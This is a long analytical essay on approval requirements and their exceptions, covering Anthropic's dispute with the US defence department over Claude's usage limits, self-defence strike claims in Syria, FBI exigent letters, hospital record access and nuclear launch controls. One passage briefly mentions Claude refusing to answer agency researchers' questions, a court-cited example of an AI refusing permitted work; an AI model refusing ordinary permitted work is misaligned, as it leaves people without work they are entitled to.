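When a supplier attaches conditions to a product, the buyer can escape them by buying from someone else. The US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's AI model Claude under a usage policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic thought that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not foreseen what AI makes possible in surveillance.

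Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, the radio station WFMD reported. Taken at their word, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about whether a supplier should be able to forbid them.

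A ban on lethal autonomous warfare in effect requires a human to make the decision to kill. Whether Anthropic also wanted to be an approver is disputed. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that its leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even if Michael's account is right, the calls would have concerned only uses that the contract otherwise prohibited.

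The condition was written policy, but Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a use that broke it.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department at about the same time. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. It is therefore disputed how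 much of the human-decision condition the OpenAI deal preserved.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had used a statute meant for sabotage by an adversary. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 against the company on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable and, unlike the dissenting judge, did not think the statute required a hostile motive on the supplier's part.

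The two courts also interpreted much the same facts differently. The appeals court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court had noted that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The California court saw retaliation for speech. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court concluded that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy.

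The exclusion under the second statute remains in force despite the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

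The simplest defence of the department is that a buyer may choose its supplier. Even the California court said it was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another vendor. No law had given Anthropic authority to approve military operations, and voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a president. On practical grounds, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who had to telephone the company during an attack might not have time.

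However, the condition was meant to ensure that a person decides, and a buyer can defeat that purpose without giving any reason why a person should not, simply by finding one capable supplier that doesn't require it. The department also did more than look for another supplier. In January Hegseth had instructed that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so a supplier that wanted the condition could not sell to the department at all. The designation then gave suppliers more to lose by refusing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict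 with its operational needs. If so, the next supplier's consent will be weaker evidence that it thinks the use is safe.

Both arguments seem right about different things, since choosing another supplier is lawful but also makes the first supplier's condition irrelevant. The procurement argument is much weaker as a defence of the designation, because the department could have changed suppliers without telling its contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. But even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, its condition will bind only those who use Claude. To survive a change of supplier, a requirement for human approval has to bind the department itself, through a statute or through a policy that its leaders can't easily rewrite.

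### What an approver's independence depends on

In these disputes, the approver's independence depended on her tenure, whether anyone else could authorise the same action, and whether other people learned of her refusal.

An approver's tenure is only as secure as that of whoever can end it. Cox had strong protection under a regulation, but the officials who had to honour it served at Nixon's pleasure, and the third of them revoked it. The question Saltzer and Schroeder asked about access lists applies here as well. One has to ask who may remove the approver, who may remove that person, and who may change the rule. Jaworski's regulation addressed this by involving congressional leaders, whom the president could not dismiss.

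Tenure achieves little without exclusive power. Nobody at the Pentagon could dismiss Amodei, but they did not need to. Exclusive power is also easy to overestimate, because it can belong to an office whose holder can be replaced. Richardson's refusal would have held for longer if his post had stayed empty, or if an acting attorney general had lacked the power to dismiss the prosecutor. Organisations tend to write succession rules to keep work moving, and probably seldom consider that these rules also cut refusals short.

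Making a refusal known to others lets them act on it, and is often the easiest protection. It may be enough against a false claim of clearance, as Murati's conversation with Kwon suggests. It works more slowly against an open exercise of power. The whole country knew that Richardson had refused to fire Cox, and Cox still lost his job, but that knowledge later affected the response in Congress and the terms on which Jaworski took over.

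If nobody can remove or bypass an approver, nobody can correct her when she is wrong. It therefore makes more sense to let someone outside the dispute remove her for a stated cause than to make her irremovable. Suppose the company's bank accepts transfers above $10,000 only with the finance officer's signature, and the finance director cannot appoint a new officer, even a temporary one, without the board's consent. He can still dismiss her for refusing the $14,000 bill, but the money will stay in the account until the board has heard why the post is empty and agreed to a replacement.

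## Using emergency and self-defence exceptions

A manager who wants the $14,000 bill paid today can also use the company's emergency rule. The finance officer is still the approver, but she sees urgent bills too late to stop the payment, and the manager decides whether a bill is urgent.

Most approval requirements need an exception like this, because an approver can be asleep or out of reach when waiting would do real damage. Exceptions differ in who may declare the emergency, what evidence they must give, who checks the claim afterwards and how soon. In the loosest version, the manager ticks a box and nobody checks it. In a stricter version, he writes down which production line would stop without the parts, and someone outside his department reads the note the next morning.

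If someone marks 80% of harmful bills as urgent and the company pays urgent bills without reading them, it will pay at least 80% of the harmful bills, however well the officer judges the rest.

Checking claims afterwards can discourage false ones, but each extra use of the exception makes the next false claim less likely to be caught. An auditor who has time to examine 50 urgent bills a month can check half of them if managers mark 100 bills as urgent, but only one in twenty if they mark 1,000.

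### Planned and self-defence strikes in Syria

In 2014 a US-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Khan (2021), who obtained more than 1,300 confidential casualty assessments for the New York Times, describes the approval process for strikes. Before a "deliberate" strike, meaning one planned in advance, drones often filmed the target for weeks or months, and several working groups studied the results. The approving officer needed "reasonable certainty" that the target served the enemy. The officer also had to weigh the target's military value against a computer estimate of how many civilians would die, and the final step was a legal review.

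Most strikes were "dynamic", meaning crews found and hit the target within minutes or hours. The same questions about the target's identity and the harm to civilians applied, but the answers might come from a quick look at a video feed.

The self-defence exception removed much of the remaining oversight. Troops whose lives were in danger could call in aircraft directly, without going through the strike team's lawyers and analysts. The rules let them do this to protect local allies as well as themselves, and in response to "hostile intent" as well as actual fire. Some exception like this is unavoidable, since a unit that is about to be overrun can't wait for a casualty estimate. Stars and Stripes (2021) notes that officials in Iraq had described the lighter procedure to its reporters in 2016, so the evidence for it does not depend on the later leaks to the Times.

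### Task Force 9 and Talon Anvil

Task Force 9, a classified special operations unit, ran the American side of the ground war in Syria. Its strike cell, Talon Anvil, directed much of the bombing, sometimes with fewer than 20 people at work. Khan's colleagues Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti reported on both in late 2021, relying heavily on anonymous former insiders.

In the campaign's early years, only high-ranking generals outside the unit could approve strikes, and 74% of flights returned without dropping a weapon. Late in 2016 General Stephen Townsend, the new commander, let commanders on the scene approve them. Inside the task force, according to a senior official, that authority effectively fell to the senior enlisted soldier on shift. But the cell still had to identify its targets and look for civilians, which could take hours of drone flights. Two former members said that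 early in 2017 the cell began to claim self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting.

One of them said the reasoning was that if the cell could hit an enemy position at the front, it could also hit the same kind of position 100 miles away, because that position might one day be at the front. On that reading, every enemy fighter is an imminent threat, and the exception covers everything the ordinary rule was meant to govern. Two officers said the classified rules of engagement warned against using self-defence to get around the limits on offensive strikes. The warning had little effect because the cell judged for itself what counted as self-defence.

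By late 2018 Task Force 9 was claiming self-defence for about 80% of the air strikes it called in, although its soldiers usually stayed well behind the front lines, an Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes told the Times. The figure comes from one unnamed person, and nobody outside the military can check it. It also doesn't show how many of the claims were false. Some must have been genuine, because the task force was supporting allies who were doing the fighting and was entitled to defend them. If the figure is right, though, the fuller checks applied to only about one strike in five.

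There is less evidence about whether the claims were true. Air Force lawyers at the operations centre in Qatar kept a spreadsheet comparing the unit's stated justifications with drone footage. An officer who saw it said the unit appeared to have added details, such as a man with a gun, that the footage did not show. A soldier on the ground can see things that a drone can't, so one mismatch would prove little, though a series of them is harder to explain innocently. The officers in Qatar did not think they had enough evidence to press the matter.

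A former Air Force intelligence officer said that when an analyst did not see the weapon that would justify a strike, the cell asked for a different analyst. A requester who can choose the most lenient approver has the same advantage. The officer and a former task force member also said the cell had drone cameras turned away shortly before impact, which left later reviewers with less footage to examine.

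The same intelligence officer described a night in March 2017 when footage from a drone over the farming town of Karama showed nobody moving. The cell cited a tip that one building was an enemy training centre, called the strike self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb on it. His team counted 23 people dead or badly wounded, very probably civilians. A special operations official told the newspaper that strikes in the town that day had killed 16 fighters and no civilians. No outside body has investigated. Whichever count is right, a tip about a building in a town where nobody is moving is weak evidence of an imminent attack.

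Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who had seen the classified casualty data, said the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in every year that Talon Anvil operated. He said it was ten times the rate in similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan. But he was comparing two different wars, and the campaign in Syria included assaults on cities such as Raqqa that would have killed many civilians under any procedure. So we can't use the ratio to work out how many deaths resulted from skipping checks. Lewis also blamed commanders, who he thought had put too little weight on avoiding civilian deaths.

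The commanders rejected this. Townsend denied failing to take civilian casualties seriously, pointed to the monthly public reports he had ordered, and attributed the deaths to "the misfortunes of war". General Joseph Votel, his superior, said that with so few Americans on the ground it was very hard to find out what a strike had done. Several current and former special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of recklessness. A senior official who knew the unit conceded that "imminent threat" was a very subjective test and had led to some bad strikes, but said that these were rare and that the military removed people who showed poor judgment. These replies do not address the 80% figure.

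### The Baghuz strike and its review

On 18 March 2019, five days before the Islamic State lost its last territory, an American jet bombed a crowd on a river bank near the Syrian town of Baghuz. Two and a half years later, US Central Command, which oversaw the war, acknowledged that about 80 people had died. It counted 16 of them as fighters and at least four as civilians, and said it couldn't determine which the other 60 or more were.

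Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) reprints the command's account with critical notes. After six hours of fighting, allied Syrian fighters who were under heavy fire and in danger of being overrun asked for air strikes. They reported no civilians in the area, and the nearest American troops said they could see none. The only drone feeding the strike cell had a standard-definition camera, and the cell did not know that a drone with a sharper camera was also overhead. People who later watched the sharper footage told the Times it showed two or three armed men near the crowd and no fighting that would justify the bombs.

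The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a new review led by Michael Garrett, a four-star general. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022) states that Garrett's team examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. He found that the ground commander had acted within the rules for defensive strikes. The commander had been told repeatedly that no civilians were present, and he was not at fault for relying on data that was not fully accurate. Garrett did criticise what happened afterwards, when reports came in late and nobody took the steps to close the case, so the deaths never appeared in the military's reports to Congress. He found no evidence that these failures were meant to conceal anything.

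The law of war judges a commander by what he reasonably believed at the time, and Garrett applied that test. The review can therefore clear the commander without showing that the strike cell's way of gathering information was adequate. It covers a single morning, when the Islamic State really was counterattacking, and does not examine how often Task Force 9 claimed self-defence on other days. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2022), a statement criticising the review, points out that the full text is classified and that nothing in the public executive summary suggests that investigators spoke to anyone outside the US military.

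Even if the task force often claimed self-defence too freely, that would not prove its claim at Baghuz was false. The evidence that the task force had come to use the exception routinely is stronger than the evidence that anyone abused it at Baghuz.

The later checks were weak in either case. The unit that had called in the strike made the first assessment of it. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, reported a possible war crime that day and spent two years trying to get an independent investigation. He then wrote to Senate staff that senior officers had "intentionally and systematically circumvented the deliberate strike process". Garrett denied that there is an inherent conflict in how the military investigates such cases. That is hard to accept when reviewers are judging their own decisions, even if everyone involved is honest. The Times also found that casualty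 reports went unexamined for months because the coalition had received so many.

An earlier internal investigation had recommended using high-definition video for similar strikes in future and coordinating with any other surveillance aircraft in the area. The military adopted both recommendations. Just Security notes that this amounts to an admission that such checks are feasible even for self-defence strikes.

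### General Lavelle and "protective reaction"

The US Air Force faced a similar problem half a century earlier. After President Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in 1968, American aircraft generally needed authority from Washington to strike there. The exception was "protective reaction", which let planes hit back at once if missile sites or guns fired at them or turned their radar on them.

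Between November 1971 and March 1972, aircraft under General John Lavelle, commander of the Seventh Air Force in Vietnam, flew about 28 missions against targets chosen beforehand, but reports described the attacks as reactions to enemy fire. Lonnie Franks, an intelligence sergeant at an air base in Thailand, had to help write reports of enemy fire that the crews had not seen. He wrote to Senator Harold Hughes, and the Air Force sent its inspector general to investigate. Lavelle lost his command and retired with two stars instead of four.

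In hearings before Congress that year, Lavelle argued that North Vietnam had linked its long-range radars to its missile sites, so crews could come under attack with almost no warning. He reasoned that every flight over the border was therefore already facing a hostile reaction. This stretches the exception much as Talon Anvil's reasoning about the front line did, though Lavelle's argument had a better basis in fact. He also said that his superiors had encouraged him to read the rules liberally, and he denied ordering false reports. An Air Force board that reconsidered his case decades later found no evidence that he had ordered them.

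*Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes*, published by Aloysius and Patrick Casey in 2007, reopened the question of whether Lavelle had higher authority. On a recording from 3 February 1972, President Nixon says that protective reaction should from then on include preventive strikes on missile sites, and that the military should still call these strikes "protective reaction". In 2010 President Obama nominated Lavelle, who had died in 1979, for restoration to four-star rank, but the Senate Armed Services Committee did not approve the nomination.

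The tape only partly supports Lavelle. Nixon was speaking almost three months after the disputed missions began, and a conversation in Washington does not show what orders reached Saigon. It does suggest why reports might be false even if the president had approved a strike. If a president privately widens an exception without changing the written rule, an officer who follows his wishes has to report each strike as if it met the old terms. Anyone who later checks the reports against the written rule will find no violation.

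### The FBI's exigent letters

The FBI could obtain a person's telephone records without a judge's approval by sending the phone company a national security letter. A senior official had to sign the letter and certify that the records were relevant to an authorised national security investigation. After the September 2001 attacks, a unit at headquarters started using a quicker form, the "exigent letter". In these letters, the unit told the company that there was an emergency, asked for the records immediately, and usually said that a subpoena was on its way.

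*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), by the Justice Department's inspector general, found that the FBI sent 739 exigent letters to three phone companies between March 2003 and December 2005 to request records on about 3,000 telephone numbers. The people who signed these letters had no authority to sign national security letters. In some cases there was no emergency, and in many nobody had asked a prosecutor for the promised subpoena.

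Federal law allowed a company to hand over records voluntarily if it believed that someone was in danger of death or serious injury. The exigent letters gave companies no facts to judge whether such a danger existed. They also made the request look as though the proper authority had approved it or was about to. A second report by the inspector general in 2010 described even less formal requests, made by e-mail, by telephone and on sticky notes, and found that the bureau had issued "blanket" national security letters to cover earlier requests.

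The inspector general counted about 143,000 requests made through national security letters in the same three years. The 3,000 phone numbers requested through exigent letters equal roughly 2% of that total. Someone monitoring only the bureau-wide share would have missed the problem because it was in one unit, where staff routinely requested records first and did the paperwork later. The FBI banned exigent letters in 2007, after the inspector general's count.

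### Opening patient records in Norway

Hospitals have a strong case for exceptions, since a doctor who can't open a record may miss an allergy. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined how often staff at hospitals in central Norway used such exceptions. The hospitals' shared record system gave staff access based on their job and department. Staff who needed any other patient's record could open it after giving a reason.

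In a single month, 43% of about 12,000 users used the exception to open patient records, and they opened the records of 54% of about 99,000 patients this way. The log recorded around 295,000 such openings. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was too common to count as an exception, and that the log was too large for anyone to search for misuse. At one minute per entry, reviewing a month's log would take about 4,900 hours, or some 30 people working full-time for a month.

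These figures do not show that staff were prying. Most of them were probably treating patients whose records their ordinary permissions didn't cover, for instance because the patient had moved between wards. But an employee who used the exception to look up a neighbour's record would leave an entry much like a nurse's, which made misuse hard to find.

### Autonomous weapons and the waiver for urgent need

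The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, contains two exceptions to its approval requirement for autonomous weapons, and they differ in who decides. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Their approval covers a type of weapon. The directive does not require anyone to approve each attack, although commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

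Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, by hitting objects such as incoming missiles in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, also by hitting objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

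Someone has to determine that a weapon belongs on this list. The directive calls for written records of that decision before development and again before fielding, and it leaves it to the armed services to submit the weapons that need approval. A service that wants a weapon quickly therefore makes the first judgment about whether it needs senior review. Scharre (2023), in an annotated copy of the directive, notes that a new working group can advise on whether a weapon needs approval. The directive also forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside the listed uses unless they get senior approval first.

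The deputy secretary of defence can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). This waiver is much harder to overuse than Talon Anvil's exception was, because the deputy secretary ranks above the officials whose review is waived and a unit in the field can't declare the need for itself. But "urgent military need" is vague, and the pressure to grant a waiver will be strongest in a war. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the provision a significant loophole.

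Nobody outside the department can tell how often it has waived the senior review. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or that any that did had received a waiver. If the department published the number of waivers, outsiders could tell which explanation was right without learning anything about the weapons.

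The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, but on 27 September the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reported that the new version was still not public. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the department should update its definitions without replacing them. Narrowing the definition of "autonomous" would remove weapons from the senior review without anyone having to ask for a waiver.

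The department is also changing its thinking on approval for individual attacks. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that includes a forecast that AI will start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that forecast comes true, the need for speed, now an argument for emergency exceptions, will become the reason for dropping approval in ordinary cases too.

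### When an exception becomes the usual route

A high share of exceptions shows that something is wrong with the ordinary route, but not what. In the Norwegian hospitals, the most likely problem was that permissions did not fit the work. Widening them for staff who clearly need the records would reduce the number of exceptions, so a reviewer could read a useful fraction of them. Task Force 9 found the ordinary checks too slow, but those checks protected people who had no say in the matter. More drones and analysts, or an approving officer always on duty, would have made the checks faster without removing them.

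Whether an emergency exception can be abused depends largely on whether another person could show that the claimed emergency was false. A claim such as "The site fired at us at 10.15" can be checked because firing leaves traces. There are no such traces to check if the claim is that a target might one day be at the front, or if it rests on hostile intent that the person perceiving it has sole authority to define. Whoever checks also needs evidence that the claimant doesn't control. The lawyers in Qatar could become suspicious only because they had drone footage to compare with the strike logs, and turning the cameras away would have deprived them of that footage.

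The lawyers also had no power to withdraw the exception. They could keep a spreadsheet and send reports up the chain of command, but the unit kept claiming self-defence. The usual remedies of limits on use and prompt outside review achieve little if a bad result has no effect on the next claim. One workable consequence is to suspend a unit's right to declare emergencies for planned targets after several unsupported claims, while still letting it respond to actual fire.

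Scrutiny can also discourage people from using an exception when they should. A soldier who expects an inquiry after every call for help may hesitate to call when he needs it, and a nurse may leave a record closed when she should open it. This is a reason to require little at the moment of decision and to do most of the scrutiny afterwards, when the claimant has time to explain the emergency.

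## Nuclear weapons: approval enforced by codes and two-person procedures

Reviewing a nuclear strike afterward cannot help the people it killed, so nuclear states try to do all the checking beforehand. Some have built approval into the weapon, so that the people who hold it lack something they need to use it. This is like the bank in the purchasing example, which refuses any large transfer without the finance officer's own signature. It is probably the strictest kind of approval requirement in use, but for decades other ways to use the weapons remained available alongside it.

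### Locks on the weapon

In the 1950s, an American general with nuclear weapons under his command could in practice use them. Horace Wade, who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later recalled worrying that Power controlled so many weapons and could launch them under certain conditions. Another worry was that an allied government might seize the weapons stationed in Europe, or that Soviet troops might overrun the bases where they were kept.

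A permissive action link is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without a prescribed code. A higher command holds the code, so the crew that has the weapon can't use it on its own. Early versions were basically combination locks. Later ones allow only a few wrong codes and can disable the weapon, which partly meets Anderson's condition that nobody can tamper with the check. The lock also stays with the weapon, so a thief who gets past the guards still doesn't have a usable bomb.

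Ukraine was in a similar position after the Soviet Union broke up. It had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its soil but no operational control over it, because the locks and the command system depended on Russia. In 1994 it agreed to give the weapons up. A state with its own laboratories and years to work may eventually defeat such locks, but they do rule out a sudden seizure of control.

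President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, which are coded locks, for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. The order left out weapons elsewhere. The armed services had long resisted the locks because they feared losing their independence and feared that a faulty lock would make a warhead useless in a crisis. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger found that various short-range weapons still had no such locks. The Navy was the last service to get coded controls, in 1996 or 1997. For more than thirty years after Kennedy's order, the rule that only the president could approve a nuclear strike depended on discipline and procedure alone for part of the arsenal.

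Even an installed lock may have done little to enforce approval. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and nuclear security expert, said that Strategic Air Command worried that the codes for its Minuteman missiles would not be available when needed, so it set them all to eight zeros. He said the launch checklist required crews to confirm this setting until 1977. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Blair had claimed only that the codes were set to zeros, so both statements can be true. If he was right, the lock worked but no longer made crews wait for anyone's consent, because its setting had been changed, as when the $10,000 limit is raised.

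### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people for any step that could lead to a launch. When an order reaches a Minuteman crew, both officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. If the codes match, the officers turn their keys together, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre has to do the same. On a missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer must both agree that the order is valid. A key needed for the launch is kept in a safe, and the combination arrives only with the order.

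The procedure therefore requires more than one person to verify the order and more than one to carry it out, so a single officer who is disloyal or having a breakdown can't start a launch. Requiring everyone to agree also makes it more likely that a genuine order won't be carried out. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of failing to act on a genuine order, through doubt, illness or error, a crew of two fails about 10% of the time, and two crews that must both act fail about 19% of the time. Mistakes about forged orders are not independent, since a forgery that deceived one officer would probably deceive them all.

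These officers are not approvers. The approver is the president, and their task is to establish that he has approved.

### Authority delegated in advance

If only the president can approve a strike, an enemy who kills him or cuts his communications may prevent any response. To address this, President Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders in 1957 to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if they could not reach him. This practice, known as pre-delegation, makes an exception to the requirement for presidential approval by letting someone else approve the strike when those conditions are met.

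The condition was often met. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote that Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. Felt had passed the same authority down to the next level of command, and ships and bases in the western Pacific regularly lost contact with Hawaii too. A commander can easily tell that he has lost contact, but not whether the cause is an attack on Washington or a failed transmitter. It must have been a failed transmitter nearly every time.

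Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, including during the Cuban missile crisis, and President Johnson approved a similar version in 1964. Approval given so far in advance can't take account of what actually happens. Until October 1968, one American plan called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or missing, even if that attack was conventional and regardless of who carried it out. Johnson changed the plan to a limited response against the country responsible.

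The public heard that only the president could start a nuclear war. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, told a House committee in 1976 about authority delegated to the North American air defence command, but said he seriously doubted that Eisenhower had delegated his own authority. Documents released in 1998 proved him wrong. If a senior officer could be mistaken about who could approve a strike, outsiders had little hope of knowing. Ellsberg pointed out that the secrecy also defeated the purpose of delegation, which could deter an attack on the president only if the enemy knew about it.

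Blair said that President Clinton quietly scaled the practice back around 1993 but did not collect the codes already distributed to the military. It is not publicly known whether any delegation exists today.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had the same fear, but more strongly, because accurate American missiles fired from submarines might reach Moscow within minutes. In response, they built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Its best-known part is a rocket that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to other missiles.

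Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, said that the system stayed semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. Sensors for ground shock, radiation and air pressure would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they found signs of one, the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the links worked and no further signs of attack came for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it would shut down, on the assumption that somebody was alive to give the order. If the links were down, the authority to launch would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

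Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about how much of this was automatic. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch every missile even if all the leaders were dead. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a weapons designer, agreed that the military had rejected the automatic design, and said it did so on Korobushin's advice. More recent accounts mostly support Yarynich. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in a deep bunker who would have to decide whether to launch. That version seems the most likely, and some of the contradictions may come from witnesses describing different designs.

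Yarynich also argued that the system discourages hasty decisions. A leader who receives an unconfirmed warning has a reason to launch before the missiles land. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait, knowing that retaliation will follow even if he dies. This is a good argument up to a point, because false warnings have occurred several times. But the leader approves a strike without knowing whether there has been an attack, and leaves the launch to officers who know only that sensors have detected explosions and that Moscow isn't answering.

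### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the president gives the order and never work otherwise. For a given set of weapons and communications, most steps towards one aim make the other harder to achieve. A code lock makes unauthorised use harder, but adds a way for a genuine order to fail. Delegating authority removes the dependence on one person, but the political scientist Peter Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that it raises the risk that someone uses a weapon without authority or in the confusion of battle.

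Suppose ten commanders hold such authority, each with a one in a thousand chance per year of using it wrongly. Over thirty years, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 26%. Revoking the authority removes that risk, but may give an enemy more reason to launch a surprise attack on the capital. Few other approval systems give an adversary a reason to attack the approver in order to block an action.

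Some measures help a country both keep control of its weapons and preserve its ability to retaliate. Missile submarines at sea are hard to destroy, so a country that has them can retaliate hours or days after an attack and has less need to let commanders act alone. More reliable communications reduce the time the approver is out of reach. Code locks let the United States spread its weapons more widely in Europe without giving up control, which made a single attack less likely to destroy or capture them all.

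No unauthorised nuclear strike is known to have happened since 1945, but 81 years without one is still compatible with a constant risk of nearly 4% a year, at the 95% confidence level. The record also can't show which of these arrangements prevented a strike.

### A genuine order and a justified one

In late 1973, while training to be a Minuteman launch officer, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The code in the sealed envelope can establish that the order is authentic, but not that the president is sober, has understood the warning, or has a good reason to attack.

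The Air Force removed Hering from training and then moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". At his hearing, it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being, but he lost. General Russell Dougherty said that Hering always attached his own conditions to the promise to turn his key, but Hering insisted that he had promised to follow orders. He said he had assumed there were checks higher up and only wanted to know what they were.

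The Air Force had reason not to want crews judging launch orders for themselves. The president could not count on them to launch if they did, which would weaken deterrence, and crews in a bunker know very little about the situation. But their lack of information is a reason to have someone better informed judge the order, and American law does not require anyone to do so. The president can consult advisers but does not need their agreement, and the two-person rule that covers the crews does not apply to him. China requires both the Communist Party's Politburo and its Central Military Commission to agree before its forces use nuclear weapons.

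The only remaining ground for refusing an order is the duty to refuse illegal ones. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told a 2017 Senate hearing that the military would not follow an illegal order. When asked what would happen after he objected, he said he didn't know. A president facing a refusal could look for someone else to carry out the order, as Nixon did when Attorney General Elliot Richardson refused to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor.

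In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, for a first strike, the secretary of defence should certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. This would separate two questions that Hering's training had combined. But the president can fire both officials, so the law would also have to specify who may replace them. The requirement would make most sense for a first strike, where there is usually time to think, and would be much harder to justify when missiles are already in the air.

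### Schlesinger and Milley

In August 1974, during Nixon's last days in office, Defence Secretary Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. The story rests largely on Schlesinger's own later account. Versions differ on whether he meant only nuclear orders or any unusual military order, and no written instruction is publicly known. If the story is true, Schlesinger saw a need for the same check that Hering was losing his career for asking about.

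The other case is better documented, but its meaning is disputed. On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met the officers who would handle a launch order. *Peril* (2021), by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that he told the officers to do nothing without involving him and had each confirm it. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that he had only gone over the existing procedure, in which the chairman is part of the communications as the president's adviser. He said he knew he was not in the chain of command and had not tried to insert himself into it.

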